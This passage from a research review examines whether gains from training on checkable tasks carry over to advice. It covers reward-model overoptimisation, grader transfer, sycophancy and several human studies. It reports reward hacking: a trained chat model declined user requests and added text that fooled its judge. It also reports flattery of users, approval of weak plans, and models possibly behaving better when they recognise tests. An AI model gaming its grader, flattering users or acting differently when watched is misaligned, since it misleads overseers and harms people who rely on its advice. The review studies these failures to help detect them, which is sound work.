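On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the version trained on good documents scored highest and the version trained on bad ones scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions taken from a textbook. On seven tests of chat behaviour, these two versions mostly scored similarly, and neither scored lower than the version that skipped the stage. When the model worked as an agent on longer tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

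The test closest to advice in these studies is a chat test that presents difficult trade-offs in health, education, economics, law and other fields, and scores replies for concern about long-term outcomes and respect for people's own choices. The version trained on bad documents scored higher than the version trained on good ones. The researchers have no good explanation, though they suggest that training on descriptions of failures may have helped the model recognise them.

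The multiple-choice results alone would have misled a developer into expecting the good documents to improve behaviour in the chats. The experiment also gives some evidence for transfer, because scores on all the chat tests except one, about blackmail, improved during the training on checkable tasks. That training affected behaviour in conversation more than the documents did. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

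### What separates these conversations from advice

Except for OpenAI's, the experiments all use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and usually fewer than 15 billion. These models are much less capable than the leading commercial ones, which go through many stages of training on mixed data. A stronger model might show more transfer, as Ren and colleagues found when they compared models of different ability. It might also have less to gain, like the Llama model that could already chat.

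Yin and colleagues also tested only one reply to one request, with no extended reasoning beforehand. If a user asks whether to resign, the best reply may be a question about the notice period or the rent. In a single-turn test, such a question can't lead to better advice because the user doesn't get to answer it, and the judge may well prefer a reply that simply recommends something.

The scores record which reply a judge preferred. The chat-trained models were trained with a reward model that imitates people's preferences, and another model then judged their replies by a similar standard, so their training was closer to the test than that of the mathematics-trained models. If the reward model and the judge both favour the same superficial qualities, part of the 31-point gap could reflect those qualities instead of better answers. Nobody in these experiments made a decision about a job or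 savings because of a reply. The 45% is therefore a share of the gain in a judge's preferences, and the share of any gain in how people's decisions turn out could be larger, smaller or negative.

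## Whether a learned grader stays accurate where answers cannot be checked

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on chat requests with a reward model improved conversation the most. A developer who wants better advice could likewise use a reward model to train on requests for advice. The model would then train on the kind of question people will ask it, so the developer wouldn't need to show that training on mathematics carries over to advice. But the reward model is itself trained, and people have checked its scores only on replies they could judge. We use "grader" for any model that scores replies, whether a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The developer needs the grader to stay accurate on replies that people can't judge.

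### How training moves the target

The replies a grader has to score can differ in two ways from the replies people checked it on. They can be about a different subject, as when people checked the grader on mathematics or simple factual requests and the developer uses it for advice. They also change during training, because the language model learns to write more of whatever the grader scores highly. Every update to the language model therefore changes the replies to be scored, whereas the target in the transfer problems discussed so far stayed the same while the developer studied it.

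Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines the resulting gap as the mismatch between a grader's loss on the replies that supplied its training data and its loss on the replies of the optimised model. The size of the change can be calculated. Suppose training maximises the grader's average score $\hat r$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best possible model is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

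where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects the problem to importance weighting. The grader's error on the new replies equals its error on the old ones when each old reply is weighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z(x)$. The replies with the highest scores get the largest weights, and these include the ones the grader overrates.

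### A grader that is right about 99% of replies

Suppose a model answers requests about resigning. Of its replies, 49.5% are good and deserve a score of 0.8, and 49.5% are weak and deserve 0.4. The grader scores all of these exactly right. The remaining 1% call the user's plan brave and mention none of its risks. They deserve 0, but the grader gives them 1. The formula above shows what happens as the developer lowers the KL penalty:

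| KL weight $\beta$ | Flattering replies | Grader's average score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The advice improves at first, because training replaces weak replies with good ones, but then becomes nearly worthless while the grader's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported this pattern in 2023. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found it both in reinforcement learning and when a developer samples many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the example, if the developer samples 100 replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flattering and is therefore kept.

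Testing the grader more thoroughly beforehand might not reveal the problem. A random sample of 200 replies has a 13% chance of containing no flattering ones. If only one reply in 10,000 were flattering, almost no sample of practical size would include any, yet at $\beta=0.025$ flattering replies would still make up 38% of the trained model's output.

A low average error therefore puts no limit on the damage unless something also limits the training. Fluri and colleagues made this point in general form in 2024, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: low error in a reward model need not mean low regret. Regret is the difference between the best achievable true score and the score of the model that training produces. Let $u$ be the true score, $\pi^*$ the best model and $\hat\pi$ the model with the highest average score from the grader. Leaving out the KL penalty,

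$$\text{regret}\le \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[u-\hat r]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-u].$$

The first term is how much the grader underrates the best model's replies, and the second is how much it overrates the trained model's. Both differ from the error that the developer measured on the original replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the same difficulty, in which a grader can be accurate on average while training concentrates on the replies the grader overrates most.

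### What limits the damage

A strong enough KL penalty does give a guarantee. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no reply's weight can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, so the grader's average error on the new replies is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its average error on the old ones. In the example, the old error is 0.01, so with $\beta=0.5$ the new error is at most 0.074. The grader's average score for the new replies is 0.68, so their true average is at least 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 before training. With $\beta=0.2$, the limit on the error is 1.48, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1 anyway, although the advice is better there than at $\beta=0.5$.

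So a developer can prove that a little training against an imperfect grader helps. But the proof requires the grader's error on replies to requests for advice, so an error of 1% measured on mathematics would not be enough. Measuring the error on advice requires target grades.

Real reward models have no natural maximum score, which makes the rarest errors matter even more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, where very large errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are less rare. With heavy-tailed errors, some models get an arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can make the best model arbitrarily useful. The light-tailed result can't apply to the example above, where no reply deserves more than 0.8. Kwa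 and colleagues found that errors in existing reward models were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

Another approach is to make the grader pessimistic, so that it discounts high scores where there is little evidence for them, for example by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves that a model trained against a pessimistic grader does about as well as any model in a certain family that the preference data cover well. The proof assumes that the grader could have learned the true scoring rule. For advice, good coverage would require that trusted people had compared similar advice. Averaging several graders also helps, unless they share a bias.

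A developer can also retrain the grader as the replies change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons whose replies the current model is likely to write. The method worked better than the alternatives on summaries and chatbot replies. It can correct a grader that fitted rare replies badly, but if the labellers preferred the flattering reply in those comparisons, giving them more weight would strengthen the grader's preference for flattery.

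### Graders tested on another subject

All this assumes that a grader already does well on ordinary advice. Experiments can test whether it would after training on other subjects, and GENIES was an early, broad test. Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of source and target domains. For each pair, they trained a grader on the source to choose the reply that better follows an instruction, then tested it on the target.

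In one test, a grader trained on Python problems chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history. Other tests checked whether graders had learned to recognise instruction-following or something that usually accompanies it. Graders trained on ordinary instructions often chose a disobedient reply when the request mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. They also tended to choose text to which a language model assigns high probability. Across all the targets, the main grader agreed 70% of the time with a rule that picks the more probable reply, and 66% of the time with the correct answer.

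Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark. In one, the grader is trained on mathematics and then has to predict which comment in an online debate forum got more votes. This is closer to advice than most of the tests, though a student who checked a sample of the forum questions agreed with the labels only 61% of the time. The best training method on the benchmark looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates good replies from bad ones, but it was still close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. Accuracy within a single domain was a poor guide to accuracy across domains. Standard fine-tuning had the highest accuracy within a domain, at 94% compared with 86% for the best method, but did much worse than that method across domains.

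Larger graders did better when only the subject or difficulty changed, but not on the tests designed to catch wrong rules. Training can push a language model toward the cases where the grader's rule is wrong, so Clymer and colleagues write that a grader used for training must generalise well in the worst case, not only on average.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran an experiment closer to the step from mathematics to conversation. They built two kinds of grader from each of six language models with one to eight billion parameters. An explicit grader adds a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a reply into a score. An implicit grader has no such layer, and its score is a constant times the increase in the reply's log probability since training began. The table gives the share of pairs in which each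 kind scored the better reply higher, so guessing would get 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A second mathematics collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

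A grader that scores 97.1% on mathematics does no better than chance on chat and code, and someone who had seen only the mathematics score would have had no warning. These are small models, and larger ones might do better. Transfer from chat to mathematics and code went better, and implicit graders trained on chat even scored higher on those two domains than on chat itself, so transfer between two domains need not be symmetric.

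Razin and colleagues also prove a result about when an explicit grader transfers. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the network's representations of the better and worse replies in a pair, and let $u^*$ be the direction that separates the two kinds by the widest margin in the training data. After enough training,

$$\text{accuracy on the target}\ \ge\ \text{share of target pairs with }\langle u^*,h^+-h^-\rangle>0.$$

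The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed, that replies are one token long and that the training pairs can be separated perfectly. The result fits the intuition that a grader transfers if better replies differ from worse ones in the same direction in both domains. For example, training a grader on mathematics is enough for it to judge advice if correct proofs differ from wrong ones in the same direction as careful advice differs from reckless advice. But calculating the share on the right side of the bound requires knowing which reply in each target pair is better, so this bound, like most of those in earlier sections, requires target grades.

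### Accuracy in a test and results in training

A grader might pass a test on advice and still be poor to train against. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a grader's accuracy and the quality of the model it trained, and graders with similar accuracy could produce quite different models (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites further evidence that more accurate graders do not necessarily yield stronger language models. One reason is that accuracy measures only whether the better reply scores higher, not by how much. If a grader ranks every pair correctly but gives the replies nearly equal scores, training gets little signal from it.

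Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a test can be badly misleading. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the large model on a fixed set of replies, with 100 meaning perfect agreement, and then used the judge to train chat models.

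| Judge used in training | Agreement | Large model's verdict after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Poor |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the large model | 85.9 | Very good |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the large model | 89.3 | Very good |

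Agreement barely predicts the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement produced a poor result, and two judges with nearly equal agreement produced opposite results. In the poor cases, the chat models earned nearly the highest possible scores from their own judge while their scores from the large model fell. Bigger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

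The very good verdicts were mistaken too. When Liu and colleagues read 100 replies from one of these chat models, they found that it consistently declined the user's request and added text that misled the judge into approving. Changing the large model's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on a judge not used in the training. GPT-4.1 chose this eight-billion-parameter model's replies over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard.

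The experiment used a model as its standard of quality, so it can't measure how far any of these judges were from what people want. It does show that the same trick can work on a second judge, so a person has to read the replies.

### Learning from easy answers or from none

Developers want graders for questions that people can't judge reliably, such as whether a research proposal is promising. One idea, easy-to-hard generalisation, is to train the grader on easy questions with known answers and hope that it applies the same standard to hard ones. Another, unsupervised elicitation, uses no labels and looks for a signal inside the model that behaves as truth should, for example by giving opposite values to a claim and its denial.

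In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under conditions likely to arise in real use. They asked Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters to tell true statements from false ones, or safe commands from malicious ones. Some methods used the model's answers, and others trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

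One challenge was data in which another feature was more noticeable than truth. On a collection of political claims, most methods sorted by political leaning instead of accuracy, even though the prompt clearly asked for accuracy. Another challenge was imbalanced training data, such as a set with few or no malicious commands. The methods spotted malicious commands poorly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features like length, and imbalanced data often made them worse.

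The last challenge most resembles giving advice. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good grader would be confident about the solutions and uncertain about the opinions. The methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the solutions, and one classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Whether to leave a secure job also depends partly on what a person values, and a grader trained on arithmetic might similarly treat its own leaning as the right answer.

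Combining several probes sometimes helped, as did combining easy labels with unsupervised training, but no technique was reliable on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues did not test every kind of method, and they describe some of their datasets as unrealistic. They also warn that people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

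### When a student can exceed its supervisor

The people who grade advice make mistakes, so a grader that only copied them would be no better than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can do better than a weak supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

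$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. Burns and colleagues then added a term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers even where the labels disagree. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. These results are encouraging, but the student did worst on the task most like grading advice, predicting which chatbot reply people preferred, where it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

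A standard fact about projections gives conditions under which a student is certain to beat its supervisor. Let $f$ be the true scores for replies to requests for advice, $w$ the supervisor's scores and $s$ the student's. Measure the distance between two sets of scores by their mean squared difference, $d$. Suppose the student picks, from a class of possible scoring rules, the one closest to the supervisor's scores. If the class contains the true rule, and also contains every average of two of its members, then

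$$d(s,f)\le d(w,f)-d(s,w).$$

Because the class is convex, the lines from $s$ to $w$ and from $s$ to $f$ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so $w$ must be further from $f$ than $s$ is. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.09 and the mean squared difference between the student and the supervisor is 0.04, the student's mean squared error is at most 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

The student improves by failing to copy mistakes that no rule in its class can reproduce, such as a tired labeller's random slips, which nothing in the reply predicts. But if the labeller generally favours warm replies, the student can copy that bias exactly, because a strong model can easily represent warmth. Then $s=w$ and the guaranteed improvement is zero.

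A developer can check part of this without target grades. The distance between student and supervisor can be measured from their scores alone, and an explicit grader with fixed representations meets the condition about averages, because all graders in its class are weighted sums of the same features. But nobody can confirm from ungraded requests that the class contains the true rule. If it doesn't, a large distance may mean that the student is too limited to learn what the supervisor knows. The supervisor's error is also unknown. So the theorem explains how a student could do better than its supervisor, but using it to bound the student's error on advice again requires trusted grades.

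### What the model may already know

The best argument for optimism is that a grader may have already learned what good advice is during pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that strong pretrained models should already have good internal representations of the tasks people care about. For example, a model that can write complicated code presumably also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Training then only has to bring out that knowledge, which should take much less supervision than creating it.

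The GENIES experiments offer some support. Clymer and colleagues also trained graders directly on each target, using at most 650 examples, to estimate the underlying model's ability. The best of these graders came close to perfect accuracy on most targets, so failures across domains seldom came from a lack of ability. The source examples fit several rules, and a few hundred target examples were enough to show which one the grader should learn. The experiments paired clearly good replies with clearly bad ones, so grading real advice would probably take more examples.

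This makes the optimistic case more plausible, but it also shows that even a small amount of supervision has to include examples from the domain where the grader will be used. If the models that Razin and colleagues tested represented the quality of a conversation, training on labels from mathematics did not get them to use that representation when grading. A developer who wants to grade advice would do much better to spend money on a few hundred comparisons of actual advice than on another hundred thousand marked proofs.

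The developer would also need new grades as the model's replies change. Suppose the developer trains in five rounds and, after each, has people grade 500 new replies from the current model, for a total of 2,500 grades. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, none of the five averages overstates the true average for its round by more than 6.8 points. This guarantee holds even if the grader used in training was badly wrong. In the flattery example, the true average falls from 0.69 to 0.38 between $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, so people's grades would reveal this drop while the grader's score was still rising.

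## How finished models perform when people need judgement or advice

A developer can also test a finished model directly on the judgement people want from it, without first settling whether performance transfers across domains. The results can then confirm or contradict predictions based on the model's mathematics score.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. No program can check which proposal is better, and a poor choice can waste months of work.

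The main difficulty was getting human scores worth predicting. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

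| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept the preferences from those comparisons, required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time.

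The filters narrowed the target domain to clear cases, so the 77% and every model's score apply only to those. The unfiltered proposals had little consensus to predict. If two researchers agree 53% of the time, even a model that knew exactly how opinion divides on each pair would match a randomly chosen researcher at most about 62% of the time.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

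A reader of mathematics scores from the same months would have expected something very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, reports results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, and on HealthBench Professional, where another model grades written replies about health.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | TASTE | HealthBench Professional |
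|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | not tested | 63.4% |
| Fable 5 | 87.8% | 60% | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | not tested | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | near chance | 60.5% |
| Opus 5 | 73.2% | near chance | 56.4% |

Fable 5's error is 0.12 on the mathematics and 0.40 on the proposals, so a valid bound would need an extra term of at least 0.28. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the term would be about 0.33. Both are large for a choice between two options, where a coin toss has an error of 0.5.

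Health scores rise with mathematics scores across the five models, with a correlation of 0.86, although five models from two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the mathematics error fell from 17.0% to 2.4%, while the health score rose by only 2.9 points. Mathematics scores might therefore help someone guess which model is better on health, but a near-perfect mathematics score doesn't show how far the health score is from 100%.

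### How much weight the 60% can bear

TASTE is small, so the interval around each model's score is about 10 points either way. The estimate for researchers could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped when they limited repeated proposals. Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that Fable 5 is right at least 47% of the time, even if the 92 pairs were independent, which they are not because they reuse 50 proposals.

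Fable 5 is also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the best would have reached 60% about two times in five. There is some evidence against luck, because Fable 5's accuracy rose with more reasoning, from 48% to 60% overall and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. The evidence is stronger for the gap between the other models and the researchers than for Fable 5's lead over those models.

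The labels are preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends considerably on predicting that person's taste. Some models did better when the prompt included examples of the researchers' earlier choices. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 58% with no guidance to 66% with examples and the researchers' scoring instructions. But Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

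The conditions were also unequal. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, whereas the models had no one to discuss their answers with and typically wrote a few thousand tokens at most. Searching the literature might also help a model, since 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them did not know about earlier work.

One objection is that the models may have applied the wrong scoring rule. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Fable 5's overall score implies that it got only about 4 of them right, far worse than guessing. Researchers and models had the same instructions, which were to judge the idea itself and ignore how well the proposal answered the question. But the models' explanations relied on the question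 42% of the time for these 18 pairs, compared with 5% for the others. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

Part of the gap may therefore arise because the model is good at judging something other than what was intended. The 69% comes from a subset that happens to favour the model, and researchers agreed with one another about 79% of the time on similar pairs, but the result still makes a gap of 10 points as plausible as one of 17. This is limited reassurance for someone who wants advice. A user who asks how to word a resignation letter may need to hear that resigning is a bad idea, but a model that judges replies by how well they answer the question would prefer the well-worded letter.

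### When results decide

Models appear much better at research when results can be judged by measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used its benchmark scores to decide what to try next. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

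The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whose performance on TASTE was indistinguishable from chance. One explanation is that the model has poor judgement about untested ideas but can make up for it by testing many of them. Another is that researchers' preferences are a poor guide to what works, so a model could disagree with them and still be right. Without results for its proposals, TASTE can't show which explanation is correct. Under either one, a person deciding whether to resign is in a worse position than the agents, because they can't run a half-hour test of the decision and check its score, as the agents could with their ideas.

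*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also scored judgement by results. A model chose a series of experiments on a fixed problem in AI research, and a separate coding agent carried them out, so the model's programming skill did not affect the comparison. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the level of the best human expert with less computing, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) over eight tasks. Here a high score on checkable work would have correctly suggested good judgement.

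In those tasks, someone else had already chosen the problem, and choosing one seems to be harder for models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. Resemblance to later papers is a questionable measure of quality, since a good idea that nobody else had would score badly. But the two studies use different scoring rules, and both find that models are weak at deciding what is worth doing.

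General ability does not remove the problem either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general capabilities.

The studies above can't show whether training with checkable rewards causes this pattern, because they compare finished models that differ in size, pretraining and every later stage of training. No one has published a version of Fable 5 without RLVR to compare with the original. Identifying the cause requires experiments that change the training and hold the rest fixed, like those of Yin and colleagues, but these have used far smaller models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, solves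 extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, learned graders are as plausible a cause as answer keys.

### Approving weak plans

People often ask for advice about a plan they already have, and a useful adviser has to be able to tell them when it is bad. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 1,099 plans for machine-learning experiments. The researchers took the plans from papers submitted to a large conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each plan was sound. They labelled the plans using reviewers' scores for the original papers, leaving out papers with middling scores or reviewers who disagreed.

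With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the weak plans on average. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

| Prompt | Weak plans rejected | Strong plans approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

The last column barely changes. The strict prompt made the models more negative about everything and no better at telling weak plans from strong ones. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary prompt, rejecting 65% of the weak plans and approving 75% of the strong ones, but under the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 plans. Claude Opus 4.6, however, improved under the strict prompt, rejecting 72% of the weak plans while still approving 66% of the strong ones.

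The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have exposed flaws that nobody could have found in the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers labelled weak. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may be more critical.

If the same holds for personal plans, the user's wording could determine the advice they get. Someone would probably hear that resigning is a good idea if they asked whether it was, but a bad idea if they asked the same model to find the flaws. An average score over one kind of wording would not reveal this.

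### When a person stands between the model and the decision

In all these tests, the model sees a complete description and is scored on its answer. When people ask a model for medical advice, they decide what to tell it and what to do about its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured the difference this makes in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public in the UK.

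Each participant read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what the condition might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
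| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either question. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected nearly everyone to identify a relevant condition. Both rows used the same situations and correct answers, so a different subject or answer key cannot explain the gap. On the first question, error was at least 0.60 higher for people using a model than for the model alone.

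The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions, about equally. Participants often left out symptoms that were in the written description, so the model was answering an incomplete question. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations. Many participants then left it out of their final answer, sometimes because the model had also suggested wrong conditions and they could not tell which to believe.

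Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients played by another model, but the simulations did not reproduce these failures. Developers therefore can't rely on these simulations in place of human trials.

All three models are now old. Better models could reduce the first loss by asking for what is missing, as the participants needed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The effect of those questions on people's decisions has to be measured separately, because neither a mathematics score nor a grade for the model's replies captures it. The conversation was also not the only problem, since even when given every symptom, the models chose the right course of action little more than half the time.

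### What people like and what helps them

The medical situations were invented and had correct answers. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied people's real problems in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025). In a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted casually with it. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the advice and asked about their well-being.

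Three quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it, and an automated grader found that the advice rarely broke good safety practice. Yet a few weeks later, the advice had improved well-being no more than casual conversation had. How well the model performed therefore depends on whether the measure is how many people follow its advice, how safe the advice is, or whether it has a lasting effect on well-being.

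The last result doesn't prove that the advice was bad. One conversation is a small part of someone's month, and a good career decision may take a year to show benefits or may make the first weeks harder. The participants also reported their own behaviour. But the finding that most people follow the advice makes any error in it more serious. In the medical study, by contrast, people often failed to use a correct suggestion. People may find it easier to act on a recommendation about their own lives than to pick the right diagnosis from a list.

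Developers usually score advice by ratings given soon after the reply, and rarely wait weeks to see whether it helped. Switching from ratings to later benefit can change a model's error by as much as the average difference between the two scores, as with a change of judge. Random differences between the scores would mostly cancel out, but flattery makes the differences systematic.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model and others with one that flattered less. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.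 They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Being more willing to apologise does not necessarily make someone's life better, and some participants were presumably in the right. But participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so who was in the right does not explain the difference between them. Flattery raised users' ratings of the model but made them less willing to make peace, so a developer who chose between the two models by those ratings would have chosen the flattering one.
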